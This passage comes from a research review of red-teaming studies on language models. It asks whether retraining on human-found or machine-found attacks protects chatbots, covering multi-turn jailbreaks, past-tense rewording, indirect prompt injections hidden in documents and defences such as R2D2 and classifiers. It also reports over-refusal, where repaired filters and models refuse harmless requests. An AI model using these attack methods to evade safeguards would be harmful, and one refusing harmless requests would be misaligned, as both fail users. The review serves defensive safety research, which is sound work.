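The retraining also worsened performance on ordinary comments. F1 on the Wikipedia test fell from 83.3 for A₀ to 78.0 for A₃, entirely because of more false alarms. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. In a batch of 1,000 such comments, 91 of which were offensive, A₃ would catch about four more offensive comments than A₀ and wrongly flag about 19 more harmless ones. S₃'s precision was still 82.2%, so the extra false alarms came mostly from training on attacks rather than on more offensive messages. A chatbot with a filter that had this fault would refuse too many harmless requests.

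### Goading the chatbot itself

In 2020, Xu and colleagues applied the procedure to chatbots. They collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 utterances, and other workers checked the labels. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. The collection is known as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, after the conference version of the paper, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021).

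Classifiers trained on the earlier attacks did poorly on the new ones. Dinan and colleagues' best conversation classifier scored an F1 of 48.3. Xu and colleagues trained a larger classifier on the same earlier data, and it scored 85.9 on held-out attacks from the 2019 study but only 60.7 on the new attacks against chatbots. Adding a large amount of automatically labelled conversation raised the score on the new attacks only slightly, to 61.5. Adding the new attacks to the training data raised it to 80.8 and lowered the score on the old attacks by only two points.

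These F1 scores overstate how well the older classifiers did on the new test set. Because 36% of its utterances are offensive, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 53, higher than the 2019 classifier. In the older attack sets, where a tenth of the messages are offensive, flagging everything would score about 18. The larger classifier's drop from 85.9 to 60.7 between the older and new sets therefore understates how much its performance declined.

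The reason the new data helped so much is less clear. When the researchers cut the training examples down to single utterances, the score dropped only from 80.8 to 78.3, and they concluded that the adversarial element mattered more than the conversational context. But unlike the old data, the new data came from conversations between people and bots, and there were tens of thousands more examples of it. The study had no equally large set of ordinary conversations between people and bots for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the setting.

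To compare whole chatbots, the researchers took 180 conversations in which people had goaded a bot, had each chatbot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge it. BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, replied safely 55.0% of the time without protection and 78.2% with the 2019 classifier as a filter. A newer filter trained on the same kinds of earlier data raised the rate to 87.2%, and the filter also trained on the new attacks raised it to 94.4%. The remaining failures included answers to polite questions that contained no offensive words.

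"Baked-in" safety, here a chatbot trained to change the subject, came out behind the newer filters. Two fine-tuned versions gave safe replies 75.6% and 78.3% of the time. The first learned from the same classifier that achieved 87.2% as a filter, so much of the classifier's protection got lost on the way into the chatbot. The baked-in version did far better when nobody was attacking it. On conversations from the discussion site Reddit, it cut the share of replies that an automatic classifier flagged from 10.0% to 0.9%, a reduction of more than 90%. Under attack, it cut the share of unsafe replies from 45.0% to 24.4%, a reduction of less than half. A developer who had tested only on Reddit conversations would have thought the repair nearly complete. (It also changed the subject in two thirds of those conversations, though hardly ever in friendly ones.)

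The 94.4% figure comes from a static test built on the 180 conversations, which were attacks on six other bots. Nobody in the study attacked the bot with the best filter. When workers attacked the others live during data collection, unprotected BlenderBot gave offensive replies 29% of the time, the two baked-in versions 19% and 24%, and two bots with the newer filters 10% and 11%. The order is much the same as in the static test, but Xu and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare bots, because the workers' skill varied during the collection.

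They measured some of that variation. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance in a conversation, as workers learned that bot's weaknesses, and by about 4% with each further task a worker completed. Workers who did well at first were also more likely to return. New instructions that suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity also made the attacks more effective. These effects complicate comparisons between rounds. A falling success rate understates the chatbot's improvement if practised attackers return each time, but overstates it if beginners replace them.

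### Many rounds or a few

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a task unrelated to safety, natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. Workers in three separate groups wrote 550 statements per round about ten short passages. One group had no model to fool, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers then trained a model on each group's statements and tested it on nearly 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same passages without a model to fool.

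For the first four rounds, workers who wrote examples without a model produced the best training data, but this advantage then disappeared. After 20 rounds, training on attacks against the updated model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than training on the data written without a model. Training on attacks against the fixed model gave accuracy between the two. People scored 93.2%, still well above the best model after 20 rounds on ten passages.

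Wallace and colleagues attribute the reversal to variety. People who write freely tend to repeat themselves, so their examples eventually add little, while people who face an improving model have to keep finding something new. Their statements were less alike and grew grammatically more complex from round to round. A small set of difficult and varied examples is hard for a model to learn from, which would explain the slow start. Workers also fooled the updated model less often as the 20 rounds went on, while their success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly level.

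The 2019 results fit the early part of this pattern. After three rounds, S₃ still outperformed A₃ on the Wikipedia comments and on offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a classifier. More rounds might have closed that gap, but the study ended after the third. They would also have been expensive, since an adversarial example in the language-inference study cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

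The workers had attacked a model called RoBERTa, but their statements also helped a different model, ALBERT. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 85.8% with the data from the updated model and to 83.1% with the data written without a model. Attacks found on one model can therefore help repair another. The twenty rounds improved the model substantially on the ten passages they covered, but on existing test sets with different passages, none of the three collections produced a clear gain over the model the researchers had started with.

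That second result is the more relevant one for chatbots, because attackers can choose any subject and any style. With about 700 training examples per passage, workers could cover much of what there was to ask, but nobody can do that for every conversation a chatbot might have. People also usually agree on whether a statement follows from a passage, while they often disagree about what is offensive. And because the expert test did not consist of attacks, the gain there is evidence of broader competence, not of resistance to a determined attacker. The study makes a reasonable case for continuing the method past three rounds, but it gives little reason to expect that 20 rounds would protect a chatbot against a style of attack that none of those rounds contained. Wallace and colleagues call for the experiment to be repeated on other tasks.

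### Human attackers against newer systems

Developers have since applied the cycle to much more capable models, though usually without the controls used in the early studies. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe how Microsoft repeatedly red-teamed its Phi-3 models, collected new training data and retrained them. They report that this "break-fix" cycle significantly reduced harmful content, but that the models keep the fundamental limitations of any modern language model. Their conclusion covers the cycle as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the later rounds improved on the first.

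*IH-Challenge* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison but tests only one repair. Its training set teaches a model which instructions take priority when they conflict, such as when a user tries to override the developer. The researchers recruited 127 people in the United States to attack OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini before and after retraining. Participants competed for cash bounties and revised their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model, up from 33. When a second copy of the retrained model checked the replies, success fell to 7.1%. The attacks were new, but the tasks came from the same 19 types as the training set, so the result is closer to Dinan and colleagues' second round than to their fourth.

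Another way to measure progress is the time an expert needs to break a system, which, unlike some scores, doesn't depend on how many tries each attacker gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the first system took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, but the second required a new one. This is consistent with developers having repaired known attacks. AISI attributes the improvement partly to faster discovery and repair, but also to better safety training and extra monitoring, so the contribution of the repairs alone is unknown.

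The progress was uneven. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse, and AISI found it much easier to get the same model to comply with other kinds of harmful request. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2019 rounds is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports human attacks on four successive classifier systems guarding Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had to find one method that worked on eight test questions. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

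| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| First check uses the model's own activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rate at which attackers found vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but this drop is based on very few successes. If the last system had been no better than the first, its attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the classifiers guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

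The biggest change, which also did not involve training on more attacks, was to let one classifier read both the question and the reply. People had beaten the first system partly by getting replies whose harmful meaning was clear only to someone who had also read the question, which the classifier that checked replies never saw. Cunningham and colleagues used the existing question classifier to read both, with no special retraining. In the conversational round of 2019, the classifier likewise did better once it could read what came before the offensive line.

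How much effort attackers make still matters a great deal. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single method that got the third system to give all eight answers in the required detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

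## Whether training on machine-found failures protects against people

Human attacks are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use a language model to find attacks. They then train the chatbot on those attacks, but the fix has to work against the attacks of people who use the released chatbot.

### What each kind of attacker finds

A machine search keeps only the attacks that its judge counts as successes, so it can't find kinds of failure that the judge doesn't recognize. Among the kinds the judge does recognize, the search drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) note in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacking model trained with a typical safety classifier might draw out only profanity, even though the classifier can detect many other harms. They add that most safety classifiers have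 seen few examples of malware or data theft, so a search that relies on one will probably miss these.

People bring their own goals, including some that no judge has a category for. They know what a real user might plausibly say. They can also recognize when a hesitant refusal means a chatbot is close to complying, and keep trying for half an hour. But they get tired, repeat themselves and cost money. Padmakumar and colleagues regard human and automated testing as complementary, with people supplying creativity and realism and machines supplying scale.

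### Machine-written questions beside human ones

Perez and colleagues made the first large comparison of the two in 2022. They generated questions in four ways. In the simplest, a language model continued a list headed as questions to ask someone. The second method added five earlier questions to the prompt as examples, and favoured those that had worked. If r is the judge's probability that the chatbot's reply to a question was offensive, the chance of choosing that question as an example was proportional to

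e^(r/0.1)

so a question that scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1. The third method fine-tuned the attacking model on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. The fourth used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned attacker:

loss = α × (drift from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

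The penalty is meant to keep the attacker from settling on one successful question. With α at 0.3, it was too weak, so most of the questions were about being invisible. With α at 0.4, fewer questions drew offensive replies, but the questions were about as varied and as successful as human ones.

The human questions were 2,598 conversation openers from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Of these, 36% were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of questions from the simplest machine method and at most 19% from reinforcement learning. Machine testing also found phrases that were absent from the human data, including 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies from DeepMind's chatbot and 35 of the 100 phrases in the machine's questions most likely to provoke such replies.

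These counts cover only failures that the machine found and people missed, and the paper has no matching figure for the reverse. The crowdworkers had also been talking to other chatbots, which had their own flaws. The comparison used only people's opening questions, leaving out everything they did later in the conversation. The judge had learned what counts as offensive from the same human data, so the machine search still depended on people's earlier work.

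Perez and colleagues suggested many fixes. They had traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training text, which a developer could delete before training the next model. A developer could also block phrases that often appear in offensive replies, or add examples in which a speaker rejects a question's premise. They also proposed retraining on the failures, and training the attacker and the chatbot together. They tested none of these fixes, so the study shows that a machine can find many failures, but not whether fixing them would make the chatbot harder for people to attack successfully.

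### How long people needed before and after a repair

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, repaired a system and then timed people attacking it. The system, built at the research organization Redwood Research, continued short stories, and it failed if it added a sentence in which somebody got hurt. A classifier screened the proposed sentences. The attackers tried to write a passage that plainly involved an injury but that the classifier would label harmless.

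Contractors first wrote 1,492 passages by hand as training attacks. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept only the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still passed. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. GPT-3 thus wrote about two thirds of the new training passages, but many of its paraphrases failed as attacks. When people checked them, only 21% still described an injury, compared with 46% of the handwritten passages and 62% of the tool-assisted ones.

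The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find one successful attack.

| | Original classifier | After training on all three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The repair roughly doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier. But attackers with the tool needed only six minutes longer to beat the repaired classifier than attackers without it had needed to beat the original. A modest improvement in attack methods therefore cancelled most of the gain. The measurements without the tool are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the repaired classifier.

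Ziegler and colleagues do not report whether the people they timed had also written training attacks. If many had, the test measured resistance to familiar attackers, and newcomers with other ideas might have done better or worse. The main comparison was otherwise careful. Each day the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier without revealing which one, so a few skilled people could not distort the result by all attacking the same version.

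That comparison also gives some evidence that training on machine-written attacks can make a system harder for people to beat. The researchers tested four classifiers, each trained with one more set of attacks than the one before, and each took longer to break than the last. One of those steps added only GPT-3's paraphrases. The total number of training examples stayed at 166,210, so the improvement did not come from having more data. But the paraphrases reworded attacks that people had invented, so it is unclear whether attacks invented by a machine would help as much.

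The team tried and failed to train a language model to invent attacks, for a reason that applies to machine searches in general. To reward the attacker, they needed an automatic way to detect injuries that their best classifier missed. Any program that could do that reliably would be a better classifier, and they would have used it as the filter. They tried rewarding passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but the disagreement was often just a false alarm by one of them, and the attacker's passages were too much alike. People did not have this problem, because they could see that a character had died. The difficulty is smaller when a program can check the outcome, for example whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address.

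The result also depended on who attacked. Contractors' successful attacks were mostly borderline cases, in which an injury was only implied. One of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a passage that the repaired classifier failed to flag even though a character unmistakably died. The repair made no measurable difference to ordinary failures. On 100,033 new passages not written as attacks, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries.

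### People against defences that had stopped machines

By 2024, researchers had reported that automated attacks almost never succeeded against several defences. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four of these defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model. The red-teamers tried to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Up to three people tried each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker, a human reviewer and an automated judge all agreed that it had worked.

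On the three openly available defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The combined rate favours the automated attacks, because it counts a request as broken if any of the six worked. Two of the six also had access to the model's internal workings, while people had only a chat window. On the fourth defence, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, though in a different test set-up. People's successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

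Automated tests also ranked the defences wrongly. Cygnet looked stronger than a related open defence in those tests, but people broke Cygnet more often.

Much of the gap may come from the human attackers' ability to reply to the chatbot. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn, while each automated attack was a single message. Li and colleagues did not test people who were limited to one message, so their results can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of being able to reply. Machines can also hold conversations. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used them to generate thousands of dialogues of up to 16 turns, and the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogues went on. A fix trained on machine-led conversations might therefore have resisted the human attackers better than the defences Li and colleagues tested.

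None of the four defences was a repair in this report's sense, either. Li and colleagues left out defences trained against a particular attack, because these might have overfitted to it. The results therefore don't show what training on machine-found failures would have achieved, but they do show that resisting automated attacks is poor evidence of resisting human ones. That matters to any developer who tests a repair only with automated attacks.

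A further experiment suggests that people's advantage depends on what they know. Li and colleagues asked red-teamers to recover knowledge of dangerous biology from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. On 43 questions, the red-teamers beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points. But they found the work hard enough that the researchers dropped the 30-minute limit, and they succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defences. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity, and the researchers suspect that an attacker needs some.

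### What public competitions add

Large competitions are now the best evidence of what many people can do against current models. They offer prize money and involve new attackers and new attacks. However, most of the attacks are prompt injections against agents, so the results don't carry over directly to chatbots that say offensive things.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The low rate was little comfort, since every model failed repeatedly at every kind of behaviour that the contest targeted. Attacks hidden in outside material such as documents and logs succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat. (These rates count whole sessions,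 which is why both are higher than the rate per attempt.)

The next contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder to win because attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and usually also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model continued at a roughly steady rate until the end, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. No attack on Opus succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Gray Swan has repeated the contest since, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

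If an attack that works on one model also works on others, a developer can learn from failures found in other models. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over in this way by taking 2,679 that had succeeded and replaying each one on all the models.

| Model that the attacks had beaten | How often they succeeded on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
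| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25% to 64% on the weaker models |

Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones but poorly from weak to strong. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 contest, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. A developer who collects attacks by having people attack a weak model, because it is cheap or openly available, may learn little about how a strong model fails. However, the Opus row is based on only 44 attacks, and contestants could reuse a trick that had worked on one model against the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

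A few contestants contributed much of the material that worked most widely. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attack templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and found five groups. One person contributed all of the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. Without those four people, the contest would have given a noticeably different picture of how people attack, which is a reason to be careful with any human test that recruits a few dozen volunteers.

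### Why old human attacks prove little

Some results seem to show that machines now write more effective attacks than people do. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmful requests from scratch and tested them on eight large models from 2024. The requests succeeded between 29% and 84% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. Requests from four older collections, which the researchers classed as human red-teaming, succeeded at most 8% of the time on any model and often not at all.

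Diao and colleagues trained a program to predict how many of six small models a machine-written request would break, kept only requests with predicted scores of five or six, and sent the rest back for rewriting. The older requests had not gone through this process. Diao and colleagues attribute the older requests' low scores to their simplicity, and note that public collections may end up in the training data of later models. Machine-written attacks also did poorly on some models. One older automated method succeeded 87% of the time on a DeepSeek model but about 2% of the time on two Llama models.

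The bigger problem, which affects every static test, is that a replayed prompt can't respond to a refusal, whereas the person who wrote it would try something else. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much this can matter. The older prompts succeeded at most 3.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 0.8% against Claude. Both models were also in the 2025 contest's tests, where nearly all models broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries when faced with attacks that people had just developed against models of that generation. Nobody would have predicted this from the older prompts' results alone, although the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and success within 100 tries is much easier than success with a single prompt.

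The same caution applies to more recent and more impressive replays. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had trained on machine-found attacks, resisted every human attack replayed from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The replay was a real held-out test, since people had written these attacks and a machine had generated the training attacks. But the contestants had written them against older models, and an attack often failed even when Dziemian and colleagues reran it on the model it had originally beaten. The replay therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist the same contestants if they had three weeks to attack it directly.

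It is also unclear how long human attacks will remain harder to defend against than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models. Wallace and colleagues report that their own attacking model outperformed people in the contest's scenarios, but caution that people may still find whole classes of attack that the model would not try.

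### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have trained a model only on machine-found failures and then recruited new people to attack it. *IH-Challenge* comes closest. Its human attackers competed for a bounty, usually $510 for each pairing of a system and a type of task, yet they were less successful against the retrained GPT-5 Mini than against the original. That is encouraging, but comparing one model before and after retraining can't show how much any one source of training attacks contributed.

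A direct test would compare three copies of one model. The developer would train the first on machine-found failures, the second on the same number of human-found failures, and the third, as a control, on plain harmful requests. New human attackers would be randomly assigned to the copies, as in the study by Ziegler and colleagues, without knowing which copy they had, and would have enough time to hold a conversation. If the machine-trained copy resisted the attacks better than the control, that would show that training on machine-found failures also helps protect against people. If the human-trained copy did better still, that would show that the machine's search had missed something that people find.

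Cost may be one reason why nobody has done this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people succeed on 12% of tasks against one copy and 18% against another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the developer needs about

7.84 × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.06² ≈ 550

separate attempts at a task on each copy. If each attempt takes the full half hour that Li and colleagues allowed, that comes to some 275 hours of skilled work per copy, and more if the same person makes several attempts, because one person's attempts resemble each other. The sum is well within the means of a large AI company, and much smaller than the effort that went into either competition.

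## Why a repair can stay tied to one attack style

Retraining a chatbot on the attacks that beat it is a form of adversarial training, which researchers had already studied closely in image classifiers. They described exactly what such training can guarantee. They also showed early on that a model can get much better at resisting one kind of attack and no better, or even worse, at resisting another.

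### What adversarial training promises

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective in a form that later work has kept. The developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label and E is the average over ordinary images. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S, and the loss L grows as the model does worse. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the most damaging allowed change to each image. The outer minimum is the repair, which looks for parameters that keep the loss small even under that attack. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, S contains every change that moves no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount.

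A model that brings this quantity close to zero resists the changes in S, including those that no attacker has tried. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Let A be a set of ways to disguise a request. If a chatbot refuses every harmful request under the worst disguise in A, its failure rate R_Q is zero for any mix Q of those requests and disguises. This is much stronger than a low R_P, which is only an average over the training attacks. But the formula doesn't include disguises outside A. If A contains no ciphers, two chatbots can score equally well on the objective even though only one of them resists ciphers, and nothing in the training favours that one.

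The promise also depends on the attack finding the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that theirs came close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time, so a much worse change within S seemed unlikely, at least among those that this kind of search could reach. Chatbot developers have no such assurance, because nobody can define the set of all texts that ask for the same harmful thing. In practice, A is whatever the search returns, and the search may keep returning one idea, as when the attacking model of Perez and colleagues kept asking about invisibility.

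### What happens when the distortion changes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested how far training against one set S protects against another. They used photographs from 100 classes and five kinds of distortion. Three kinds alter pixel values directly, changing every pixel a little, a few pixels a lot, or something in between. A fourth alters the patterns that JPEG compression uses to store an image. The fifth, elastic distortion, warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Using several strengths of each kind gave 32 attacks. The researchers trained classifiers against each kind at a range of strengths and tested every classifier on every attack.

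Training against strong elastic distortion generally improved accuracy on strong elastic distortion and reduced it on all the other kinds. Training on the in-between kind of pixel change carried over much better. Classifiers trained this way did slightly worse against small changes to every pixel than classifiers trained on those changes, but they did better against everything else. How far a repair carries over therefore depends on which attack the developer trains against. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers describe poor transfer between attacks as overfitting to the type of distortion used in training. In a chatbot, the equivalent is attack-specific overfitting, where the chatbot learns to resist the features of the attacks it was trained on rather than the harm behind them.

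Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the conflict between two attacks is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. A classifier has to guess a label, +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue equals the label most of the time. Each weak clue is a random number whose average is slightly in the label's direction. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.02 in that direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

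Suppose one attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.04, which reverses the lean of all the weak clues but barely changes the strong one. Another can change the clues by a total of 2, which is enough to flip the strong clue but too little to have much effect on a sum of about 200. A classifier can resist the first attacker by relying on the strong clue, or the second by relying on the sum, but it can't resist both. After the small shifts, an input labelled +1 has a strong clue that usually points to +1 and weak clues that lean towards −1. An input labelled −1 looks exactly the same after the large change. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

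On real images the trade-off was milder. Training against several distortions at once usually produced 5 to 10 percentage points more error than training against each one separately. The worst case was a handwritten-digit classifier trained against three kinds of pixel change, all of which it appeared to resist. Its accuracy fell to 52% against attacks that don't use gradients, the slopes that most attack algorithms follow. For two of the three kinds, training had mostly made the gradients misleading, which stopped the attacks used in training without making the classifier robust.

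The proof doesn't directly apply to chatbots, because it requires a task in which no clue survives both attacks. Whether an attacker disguises a harmful request as a story or writes it in cipher, the underlying request must stay the same for the attack to be useful. A chatbot could in principle resist both attacks by basing its response on that request. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial training teaches a model to do this.

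### Training against optimized strings

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied the min-max idea to a language model. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with an optimized string. At each of 500 training steps, a search algorithm called GCG improves eight of the strings against the current model. Training then makes the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. So the attacks change along with the model, unlike those in a fixed training set.

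The researchers started from Mistral 7B, a small open model, and followed the recipe for a chatbot called Zephyr except for the repair, so Zephyr serves as the unrepaired version. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded over HarmBench's 400 text-only requests.

| Attack | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings, the training attack | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 |
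| AutoDAN, an evolutionary search | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAP, persuasion | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| PAIR, rewording by a second model | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| No attack, request asked plainly | about 65 | 14.2 |

R2D2 cut the success rate of the attack used in its training by more than 90%, but reduced TAP's by less than 10%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models may need training on several different attacks to become robust to unseen ones.

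The improvements on human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN may come from R2D2 teaching Zephyr to refuse at all, rather than from transfer. Zephyr answered about two thirds of the harmful requests when asked plainly (bottom row), so it had little resistance to begin with, and training on plain harmful requests might have produced much of the same improvement. The TAP result also looks worse when compared with the bottom row. Against Zephyr, TAP was barely more successful than asking plainly. Against the repaired model, it raised the success rate from 14.2% to 60.8%, which undid most of the repair's gain.

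One proposed cause of such gaps is that the model learns to recognize a superficial feature of the attacks rather than the harmful request. An optimized string is usually gibberish that no ordinary user would type. If every attack in the training set contains gibberish and no harmless prompt does, the model can fit the data equally well by refusing harmful requests or by refusing prompts that contain gibberish. A model that learned the second rule would answer any harmful request without gibberish, and would refuse harmless prompts that happened to contain it.

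R2D2 can't have taught the model only that rule, because the repaired model also refused most plain requests and most human-written jailbreaks, which contain no such strings. The repair may have taught it more broadly to spot a harmful request in familiar wording, whatever surrounds it. That explanation fits better because human-written jailbreaks, like GCG, usually leave the request in recognizable words and add material around it, while PAIR, TAP and PAP reword the request itself. However, HarmBench wasn't designed to test this, and one result points the other way: the success rate of a simple method in which a language model writes its own version of the request fell from 60.0% to 7.2%.

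The repair also modestly reduced the model's general performance. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation scored out of ten, the R2D2 model got 6.0, while a standard chat version of the same Mistral model got 6.5.

### Styles that safety training missed

A model can fail on a new attack style because its safety training contained nothing like it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization when the model's general training did cover the style, as in NIST's account of translation and encoding. The paper distinguishes this from competing objectives, in which an attack makes the model's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions or to continue a text naturally.

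The researchers tested both ideas by designing attacks around them. Against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, these attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts and on all 32 prompts from the two developers' own red-teaming, which the models' safety training should have covered best. To test competing objectives further, the researchers kept an attack's form but removed the part that created the conflict. The attack then stopped working on GPT-4, which is good evidence that the conflict was responsible. The evidence for mismatched generalization is less direct, because outsiders couldn't see what the safety training contained. If the explanation is right, larger models could have wider gaps, since they learn more skills from general training that safety training may not cover.

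One direct way to test the coverage explanation is to add examples of the missing style and see whether the gap closes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) did this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, using a style much closer to ordinary language than a cipher. They found that putting a harmful request in the past tense often got past a model's refusal training. With 20 automatic rewordings of each of 100 requests, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

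They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning examples and ordinary conversations the rest, the attack's success fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. A small share of the right examples was therefore enough to close the gap, even for requests the model hadn't trained on. But the model also refused more borderline but harmless prompts. It refused 3% of them before fine-tuning, 6% when refusals made up 2% of the examples, 22% at 5%, and 61% at 30%. The tests used only plain and past-tense requests, so they don't show whether the repair helped against any other rewording.

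Missing coverage is probably only part of the explanation. Harmful requests succeeded less often in the future tense than in the past tense (61% against 88% on GPT-4o, and 5% against 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the fine-tuning data may have contained more harmful requests about the future, which would be a coverage problem. Alternatively, models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. Results from OpenAI's o1 models, which write out reasoning before they answer, partly support the second idea. In successful attacks, the models first identified the request as possibly harmful in their reasoning summaries, then often answered anyway because it referred to the past. More examples of harmful requests wouldn't necessarily fix a model that already identifies the harm but draws the wrong conclusion.

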